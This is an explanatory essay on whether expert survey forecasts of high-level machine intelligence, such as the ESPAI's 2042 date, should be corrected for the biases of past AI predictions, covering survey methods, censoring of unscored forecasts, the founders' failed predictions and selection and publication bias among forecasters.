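# Correcting surveys of AI timelines for the errors of past expert predictions

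## What the surveys ask and what a correction would change

Surveys of AI timelines ask machine-learning researchers when machines will match or outdo people at some range of work. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2042.

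Anyone planning around 2042 will want to know whether to adjust that date first. It comes from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site that covered the latest survey round and noted that the date determines how long regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. Researchers have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, so there is a record to check. If past experts' dates tended to be too early or too late, one could measure the error and move 2042 later or earlier to compensate. A shift in either direction is an optimism correction.

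Here, a forecaster is optimistic about a capability if she predicts that it will arrive earlier than it does, and pessimistic if she predicts that it will arrive later, regardless of how she expects it to affect the world. The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the date she makes it and the date she predicts. The latest ESPAI round has a horizon of 18 years, from 2024 to 2042.

### The question and the people who answer it

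Since 2016, AI Impacts has defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to set aside tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A separate question asks about the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation instead of every task. The forecast for full automation in the latest round was 2098, although the two questions seem nearly equivalent.

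Respondents also answer on the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, so their forecast is conditional. Someone who sees a real chance of a great war in the next two decades should expect a later date than 2042, even if she agrees with the respondents about everything else. This adjustment is separate from any correction for their bias.

Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asks about milestones, which are specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. A milestone counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be reached without anyone having built the system, so its resolution (the judgement that it has or has not happened) is open to dispute. Any correction based on milestones depends on those judgements.

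For its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, and respondents from the new venues held much the same opinions as the others. To guard against a lopsided sample, AI Impacts described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents about $50 and sent reminders, according to its *FAQ* on the method. About 15% of those invited that year took part.

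The latest round did a little worse, with 2,052 replies to the 19,874 invitations AI Impacts sent in December 2024 (10%). Removing people who should not have been invited left 1,580. The answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and a reader may well want to change the forecast date because of what has happened since. That would be ordinary updating on news, whereas a correction relies only on what kind of people made the forecast and how such people had done before.

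### How the answers become one date

For questions about timing, AI Impacts randomly splits its respondents into two halves. One half gets three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimates how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half gets three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimates the probability that HLMI will be feasible by each one. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a probability and a year. The second format tends to produce later forecasts, and the published dates combine answers from both.

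Three points don't give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers using the gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times. Its density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. The cumulative probability starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, so the curve cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Grace and colleagues then average the individual probabilities for each future year, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

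Averaging respondents' curves can produce a headline date that is far from what anybody in the sample believes. Suppose one respondent sees an even chance of HLMI within 10 years, another sees an even chance within 100, and both assume a constant chance per year, which is the simplest gamma curve (*k* = 1). The midpoint of their dates is 55 years, but their averaged curve reaches 50% after only 26 years, when the first respondent's curve is at about 84% and the second's is at about 16%.

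"Median forecast" can therefore mean two things: the middle respondent's date, or the 50% point on the averaged curve. In 2016 the middle respondent among those who filled in years said 40, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave as 2057. The averaged curve for the same round reached 50% in 2061. The dates that people usually quote from the ESPAI, 2042 among them, are points on averaged curves:

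| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 or 2059 | 37 or 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2060 and Portfolio gives 2059. Rounding may explain the difference, since Grace and colleagues also put that round's horizon at 37 years, which counted from the summer of 2022 ends in the summer of 2059. AI Impacts assigns many of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so not everyone in the table answered the HLMI question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered it. That year's larger sample gave a narrower confidence interval around the curve. Grace and colleagues warn that this shows a more precise estimate of the average opinion, not that opinions had converged.

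Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved. Then it came 13 years closer in little more than a year, and another five by the end of 2024. The 19-year difference between the first and last dates compares one opinion with a later one, so it doesn't show that the 2016 respondents were too pessimistic. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score any of the four dates yet. For the 18 milestone tasks on the 2016 list, respondents in the later rounds that Grace and colleagues cover gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three.

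### Multiplying the horizon or adding years

Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and AI Impacts recommends in its FAQ that readers treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Rough estimates can still be unbiased, so a correction is worth making only if the errors tend to be in the same direction.

One measure of whether forecasts lean optimistic or pessimistic is the correction factor, which is the actual waiting time divided by the forecast horizon. If a researcher in 2016 thought a milestone was 10 years off and it took 15, the factor is 1.5 and she was optimistic. If it took five, the factor is 0.5 and she was pessimistic. To correct a new forecast, one multiplies its horizon by the factor for similar past forecasts. A factor of 1.5 would lengthen the 18-year horizon in the latest ESPAI round to 27 years, moving the forecast date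 from 2042 to 2051. A factor of 0.5 would shorten it to nine years, moving the date to 2033.

The alternative to multiplying is to add or subtract a fixed number of years. The two methods assume different errors. Multiplying makes sense if researchers misjudge the pace of the work. If everything takes 50% longer than they expect, the error is larger for milestones further away. Adding makes sense if they overlook a step of fixed length, such as the time between a promising demonstration and a system that works reliably. That delay would be about as long for a milestone two years away as for one 20 years away.

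Suppose past milestones were typically forecast to take four years but took six. One can describe the error as a factor of 1.5 or as a delay of two years, and the record fits both equally well. The choice makes little difference for forecasts with similar horizons, but a large difference for longer ones. Applied to a forecast of 2042, the factor gives 2051 and the delay gives 2044. Survey records consist mostly of short-range forecasts. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

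The two methods also treat the early part of the curve differently. In the 2023 round, the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Multiplying the time from the survey by 1.5 moves those dates to 2029 and 2059. Adding 12 years also moves the 50% date to 2059, but it moves the 10% date to 2039. For someone preparing for an early arrival, that ten-year difference in the 10% date matters more than the agreement on 2059. Subtracting years can also place the event before the survey was taken, which multiplication cannot do. For example, taking five years off a three-year horizon places the event two years before the survey.

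If every respondent has the same bias, either correction can be applied directly to the averaged forecast, without going back to the individual curves. For example, if every respondent's horizon must be multiplied by 1.5, so must the headline horizon. If biases differ, the right correction for the headline date depends on who is in the sample and in what proportion. In the example of the two respondents, suppose the impatient one is optimistic by a factor of two and the patient one is exactly right. Doubling the impatient respondent's horizon moves the averaged date from 26 years away to about 41, a factor of 1.6.

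A single miss is also not enough to show a bias. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of milestones should come after their 50% dates. When a milestone comes three years after its 50% date, the forecasters may have been too optimistic, or they may have been well calibrated and this milestone was in the later half. Distinguishing between these explanations requires many forecasts, and the way those forecasts are assembled can itself create an apparent bias.

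### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The problem is that any recent collection of AI forecasts contains many censored observations, in which we know only that the event has not happened yet and so the waiting time exceeds some number of years. The obvious way to handle these cases is to leave them out. Two invented examples, both with unbiased forecasters, show the effect of doing so.

Checking only the predictions whose dates have passed selects for early dates. Suppose that in 2016 five researchers predict when HLMI will arrive, naming 2020, 2025, 2040, 2055 and 2060, and that it will in fact arrive in 2040. The average of their predictions is exactly right. In 2026 a reviewer checks the two predictions whose dates have passed, finds that both were too early, and concludes that AI researchers are optimistic. The 2055 and 2060 predictions, which are too late by the same amounts, would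 offset these errors, but their dates are still decades away.

Now suppose that in 2016 researchers predict that each of five milestones will take 10 years, and that the milestones actually take 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. Again the average is exactly right. In 2024 another reviewer checks the two milestones that AI has already reached. Their factors are 0.4 and 0.7, so he concludes that researchers are pessimistic by nearly half. Including the other three would bring the average factor to 1, but they have no arrival dates yet, so his sample contains only early arrivals.

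Two honest checks on unbiased forecasters can produce corrected dates 22 years apart. The second reviewer's average factor of 0.55 would move 2042 to 2034. The first reviewer does not know when HLMI will come, but she knows that by 2026 the wait has lasted at least 10 years. The forecast horizons were four and nine years, so the factors are at least 2.5 and 1.1. Averaging these minimum values gives 1.8, which would move 2042 to 2056.

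The remedy is to keep the unfinished cases and record what is known about them. In the milestone example, the three missing waits are all longer than eight years, so their factors are all above 0.8. The median of the five factors is therefore also above 0.8, which is compatible with the true value of 1. In the HLMI example, the same method yields much less information as of 2026. The three later predictions have factors of at least 0.42, 0.26 and 0.23, and the median of the five could be anything from 0.42 up.

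The HLMI example has another problem, which would remain even if the reviewer waited until 2060. The five factors would then be 6, 2.7, 1, 0.62 and 0.55. Their median is 1, but their mean is about 2.2, because a factor has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. A reviewer who averaged them would find strong optimism in a group whose average date was exactly right. Using medians, or averages of the logarithms, reduces this problem, though a single wildly early prediction can still shift the average of the logarithms.

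### The answers in dispute

Whether to correct the 2042 date, and in which direction, depends on which part of the forecasting record one trusts. The arguments for a later date are that decades of predictions have failed and that survey samples may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions. The date should stay where it is if the 2016 milestone forecasts show no overall bias toward early or late dates when milestones not yet reached are included. It should move earlier if forecasters since 2022 have kept underestimating the pace of progress and the latest respondents have not adjusted. It may also be impossible to estimate a reliable correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast that year's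 progress about as well as people who expected it later, so short-range accuracy did not distinguish the two groups.

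## The case for moving the dates later: failed predictions since the 1950s

The argument for a later date begins with the founders of artificial intelligence. In the 1950s and 1960s they understood the subject better than anyone else, but the work took much longer than they predicted. If their predictions were far too early, those of today's researchers may be too early in the same way, and the 2042 date should move later.

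### The founders' dates

The best-known predictions come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had worked with J. C. Shaw on a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon presented four of their predictions at a 1957 meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, and they were published early in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the list. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

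Chess has the clearest outcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, 40 years after the talk that had predicted a computer champion within ten. The correction factor is therefore 40/10 = 4. The prediction missed its deadline by a wide margin, since even in the early 1980s only the best machines played at master level, according to *ComputerChess History*, the preface to a later book on the subject. A factor of 4 would stretch the 18-year horizon of the latest ESPAI round to 72 years and move its date from 2042 to 2096. Adding Simon and Newell's 30-year error instead would move it to 2072.

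If anything, the factor of 4 is too low. It is based on a deadline, "within ten years", while 2042 is a date with even odds on either side. Someone who confidently predicts an event within ten years presumably puts the even-odds date earlier than that. If Simon and Newell's even-odds date was seven years away, the factor is 5.7.

The theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Counting that proof would give a factor of 3.9, but a person had posed the conjecture, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. The psychology prediction failed, since most theories in psychology had not taken that form by 1967 and still have not.

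Whether the prediction about music came true depends on which critics one asks. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music when Simon gave the talk, and he reported that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting". In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position.

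Predictions of general machine intelligence followed in the 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Simon writing in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

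| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Horizon | Outcome | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer is chess champion | 10 years | 1997 | 4 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any human work | 20 years | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest science | 16 years | Not yet | At least 4 |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | About 30 years | Not yet | At least 2 |
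| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 24 years | Not yet | At least 2.3 |

The last four factors treat their predictions as unfulfilled, which some people would now dispute for Minsky's. They count the wait up to 2026 and will grow if it continues. Even the smallest factor in the table, 2, would move a forecast of 2042 to 2060.

Minsky, John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester made an even earlier prediction in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They asked for ten men and two months to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer.

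*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that a careful reader in 1955 would have considered the Dartmouth proposal the most reliable estimate available. The researchers who wrote it knew what machines could do from building computers and programming languages. They broke the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Their mistake, on this account, was to assume that they could make a simple model of a complicated problem and then improve it, as they had always done successfully. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only very able people could do, and nobody had yet learned that understanding an English sentence was far harder for a machine.

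An outsider predicted AI's progress better than the field's founders did, which supports the case for later dates. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, wrote a report for the RAND Corporation comparing the field to alchemy. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", although he also wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limit. If the founders overrated an early success because they were close to the work, surveyed researchers who are equally close to it could make the same error.

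### A poll from 1972

All of these are individual statements, and nobody picked the speakers at random. One early survey exists. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. The poll took place in 1972 and had 67 participants. It asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level, and offered five answers. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the counts, which add up to 63:

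| Answer | Date implied | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | 41% |

The median answer from the 63 respondents was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this was a longer wait than almost every later survey had found, even though one might have expected this group to be wildly optimistic. When she wrote, only about a quarter of the answers had turned out to be wrong. The 50 years have since passed too. If adult-level machine intelligence has still not arrived, 37 of the 63 respondents gave dates that were too early, and the 26 who said "more than 50 years" were right.

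The typical respondent of 1972 was therefore optimistic, but so far only slightly. By 2026 the wait has lasted 54 years, so the factor is at least 54/50 = 1.08. Applying this factor to the latest ESPAI round moves its forecast from 2042 to 2043. The factor will keep rising until HLMI arrives. If that happens in 2042, as the ESPAI respondents forecast, the wait from 1972 will have been 70 years and the factor 1.4, which would have moved their forecast to 2049.

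These figures depend on a coarse set of answer options. A respondent who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and Grace suggests that some may have rounded up. If the true middle answer was 35 years, the factor is already at least 1.5 and the corrected date is about 2052. The figures also depend on the survey's wording, because "adult human level" is a looser standard than HLMI, which covers every task. Anyone who thinks the best current systems already show adult-level intelligence would date its arrival close to 2022 and would count the 50-year answer among the field's best forecasts.

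According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article hardly describes the poll's method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so we cannot tell whether "50 years" meant an even chance or near certainty.

Even so, this poll deserves more weight than the quotations in correcting a survey. Sixty-three people answered the same question at the same time, including people who would never have published a forecast. Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. The minimum factors in the founders' table range from 2 to 4, compared with 1.08 for Michie's respondents. The poll came later, and by 1972 researchers had watched the early hopes fail for some 15 years, so part of the gap may reflect what they had learned. Another part may reflect who chooses to make predictions in public.

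### Ninety-five predictions and one spreadsheet column

The case for later dates depends on a link between the failed predictions of the 1960s and today's forecasts. The best-known attempt to establish one is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. It held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

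Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if one gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He counted a group of experts as one prediction, using the median expert's date. He left dates for partial AI or superintelligent AI unchanged because the collection held about as many of one as of the other. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

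The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose them. One is that forecasters put AI just before the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it, so they rejected the theory. The other is that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, near enough to make their work seem important and far enough that they won't be proved wrong during their careers. The data fit this theory better, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

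Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the downturn in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. The horizons of these failed predictions were distributed much like those of the whole collection, and they thought it "not unlikely" that recent predictions suffered from the same biases. An advocate of later dates can now add that the latest ESPAI horizon, 18 years, falls inside the cluster. But the survey's respondents have not consistently given horizons of about 20 years. Their horizon was 45 years in 2016 and entered the cluster only in 2023.

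Armstrong and Sotala's third finding, which attracted the most attention, was that the horizons of expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. They counted 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) in the 16-to-25-year range. This seemed to show that expertise contributed nothing. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It did have eight columns recording how each forecaster had reached the prediction, including ones for causal models, philosophical arguments and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other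 33, the same numbers that the 2012 paper gave for experts and non-experts.

The label seems to have meant that the predictor was either an expert relying on intuition without giving further reasons or a non-expert relying on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer hardware would have been counted as a "non-expert". Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups because they had justified their predictions differently on different occasions. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace thought that the label and real expertise were fairly closely related. Still, she judged the match too loose to conclude much about experts from the result. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding came from an error, and Sotala suggested that a misreading of this column must have caused it.

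Armstrong supplied a new analysis, which sorted the forecasters by occupation:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers are those who work on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of a human mind. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last. Contrary to the original comparison, though, the groups clearly differ. This matters for correcting the ESPAI because its respondents most resemble the AI researchers, and only about a quarter of that group's predictions fell in the suspicious range. AGI researchers and futurists supplied most of the evidence that AI is always 20 years away.

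The error does not change the finding that the 15 failed predictions resemble the rest of the collection, because that comparison did not depend on who counted as an expert.

### From old failures to a new date

The founders' table has an obvious selection bias. People repeat Simon's and Minsky's predictions because they failed so badly, and are less likely to repeat a forecast that AI would take a long time. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about their expectations.

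Some sceptics' views are on record. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, addressed the worry that machines might become smarter than people and take over, writing in 1963 that "this bridge is a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky then offered bets on what an IBM computer of the day could eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. Muehlhauser concludes that someone who had studied the field for a week or so in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

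The database has a similar problem. Muehlhauser examined a cleaned version with 65 forecasts and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The database's compilers were working with MIRI, whose co-founder belonged to the futurist group. A search that started from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

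One way to avoid selection bias is to score everything a forecaster said. Armstrong and colleagues did this for Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which they split into 172 predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Reviews commissioned by Kurzweil had credited him with 102 out of 108. The volunteers' ratings show a mixed record, but with far more successes than a list of famous failures would suggest. They don't provide a correction factor, because the volunteers did not establish when, if ever, the false predictions came true.

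Even some widely quoted predictions are worded too loosely to judge easily. The Dartmouth proposal promised a significant advance on "one or more" problems, but it is unclear how large an advance would have counted as significant. Armstrong and colleagues call its predictions very wrong because the tasks were still incomplete in 2014, but the proposal never promised to complete them that summer. McCarthy provided better evidence of optimism in 2006, when he said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

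Simon's 1960 claim also reads differently in context, since he predicted in the same passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. This doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because people can have a comparative advantage at a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in that job than in others.

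The most extreme quotation may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". The reporter, Brad Darrach, also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and described a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon.

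Even without the doubtful cases, the chess prediction and Good's dates remain, and both were much too early. But they are not evidence that the error persisted. According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had recognised by the mid-1970s that the founders' schedule was hopeless and had grown wary of making similar predictions. The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which were commercial programs for narrow tasks. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against another round of inflated claims. If today's respondents have already moved their estimates later because of this history, applying the chess factor would correct for the same error twice.

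A different problem is that current predictions can resemble failed ones and still be correct. Suppose that HLMI will arrive in 2042, and that every year since 1962 somebody has said, out of habit, that it is 20 years away. In 1962 the true wait was 80 years, so the correction factor was 4. It fell to 3 in 1982, 2 in 2002 and 1 in 2022. After 2022 the same habit produces forecasts that are too late. A reviewer in 2022 would see that every forecast made before 2002 had failed, by a factor of at least 3 for the oldest and at least about 1 for the newest. These minimum factors average 2, and doubling the horizon of the 2022 forecast would move it from the correct date, 2042, to 2062.

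Forecasts made by habit look the same whether they are 60 years too early or exactly right. Such a habit is therefore a reason to doubt that the forecaster has much evidence, but it doesn't show how far off the date is. The comparison also included only 15 failed predictions, and they had failed by 2012 partly because they named early dates, which is the censoring problem again. Consistent with this, Armstrong and Sotala called for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline and proposed no shift in either direction. For the ESPAI, that would mean widening the curve around 2042, with the 10% date moving earlier and the 90% date later.

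## The case for moving the dates later: who becomes an expert and who speaks

Armstrong and Sotala proposed no shift in the dates, but AI Impacts later used their database to propose one. AI Impacts looked at who becomes an AI forecaster and which forecasts end up on record. If people who expect AI soon are more likely both to become forecasters and to have their forecasts recorded, the average recorded forecast is too early, and one can try to measure the error without waiting for HLMI to arrive.

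### Optimists join the field

A person's view of AI timelines depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on her temperament, such as how much she expects of technology. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people whose temperament makes them hopeful about AI are more likely to go into AI research, so the field fills with optimists even if working in it doesn't distort anyone's judgement.

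Suppose human-level AI is 40 years away, and five equally well-informed students guess 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years. The three who guessed 40 years or less find the subject exciting and become AI researchers, while the other two go into chemistry. A survey of the AI researchers gives an average of 30 years, so the correction factor is 40/30, or 1.33, even though the five students' guesses were right on average.

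The same selection can happen again inside the field, when the most hopeful AI researchers move into AGI. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, because someone with a different temperament can check an explicit calculation. AI Impacts thought that most AI forecasts depended heavily on judgement.

To measure the effect, AI Impacts first cleaned the database, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other entries, and added some that were missing. It then converted each statement to the first year in which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, so "AI will arrive in about 2045" became 2045. This method can make people look more pessimistic than they are. For example, someone who expected AI by 2020, but was discussing 2060 and agreed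 that AI would exist by then, would be recorded as predicting 2060.

AI Impacts also sorted the forecasters into four groups. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls the sorting "quick and imprecise". A colleague did most of it from his knowledge of the people, with some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, though he probably knew some of them already. For statements made since 2000, the results were:

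| Group | Number of forecasters | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median predictions of the AGI researchers and the other AI researchers are 18 years apart. About 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of the 13, presumably) were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap grew from about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups to at least 60 between the least optimistic. That pattern favours correcting by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years. But the predictions were spread over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier.

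### From a gap to a bias

AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups' forecasts as probable upper limits on the selection bias. The gap was roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and "another several decades" between AI researchers and everyone else. It reasoned that wishful thinking and other causes probably account for some of each gap, which leaves less for selection to explain. Part of each gap should also come from excessive pessimism among the people who stayed out of the field, but AI Impacts attributed most of the error to those who went in, because they are far fewer.

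Suppose that AGI researchers make up a tenth of all AI researchers, that their average date is 18 years earlier than that of the other researchers, and that the average across all AI researchers is correct. The AGI researchers' average must then be about 16 years too early and the others' about two years too late.

The problem is the assumption that the average over everybody is correct. A gap between two groups shows that they disagree, but not which of them is wrong. AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they work closest to it and see things before their colleagues do. In that case, 2033 is the better date, and the other AI researchers' dates should move earlier.

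Grace considered this explanation alongside selection and the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. She hoped to tell the three apart by the shapes of the groups' curves. The planning fallacy should shorten every AGI researcher's predicted wait by a similar fraction, whereas selection should make the AGI curve look like the optimistic end of the AI curve. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. With so few forecasters, all three explanations roughly fitted the data, and she concluded that she could not distinguish them from the curves. Still, she found it hard to imagine that selection contributed nothing.

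The gap is also a less certain upper limit on the selection bias because expertise may affect predictions. If knowing more about AI makes people expect it later, because they understand the obstacles, then expertise partly offsets the selection bias and the true bias is larger than the gap. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise "could go either way".

The shift in opinion since 2015 slightly favours the expertise explanation. The latest ESPAI date, 2042, is halfway between the AGI researchers' median of 2033 and the AI researchers' median of 2051. We would expect the field to drift towards the AGI researchers if they had inside knowledge that was slowly spreading. But the comparison is imperfect, because the two medians come from public statements and the ESPAI date comes from an averaged survey curve. A whole field can also drift towards a mistaken view. The recent forecasting record does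 not help much, since people with short timelines forecast 2025 about as well as people with long ones.

### Short forecasts are easier to find

Even if experts held unbiased views, the forecasts on record might not be a fair sample of them. Someone who thinks human-level AI is ten years away has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, and a publisher has more reason to print what they write. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) lists several such effects, although one of them, people's preference for stating surprising views, should also bring out some very long forecasts.

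Record-keeping can also introduce bias. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would, but the database recorded only Kurzweil's prediction. A subtler form of this bias is harder to avoid. Suppose ten authors each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books. The others have no reason to, so a researcher who collects forecasts from all ten books will find only early ones.

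These effects should be much weaker in surveys. Respondents usually answer because someone asked them, often anonymously, and they agree to take part before they see most of the questions. AI Impacts therefore estimated the recording bias by comparing surveys with public statements from similar people. Of seven such comparisons, three involved mixed groups, and in each of those the survey median fell within the range that the statements suggested. The other four allow a direct subtraction:

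| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 years |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 conference, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 years |
| Bainbridge, others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 years |

The average difference is just under ten years, but it depends heavily on the last row. In that row, AI Impacts used 2062 as the median for statements by "others", but its table of group medians gives 2101. With 2101, the Bainbridge survey is 16 years earlier than the statements, and the average of the four differences is zero. Either median is based on only a handful of people. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison, which would tend to hide a difference. The conversion method would too, because it can assign a statement a later year than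 the speaker believed.

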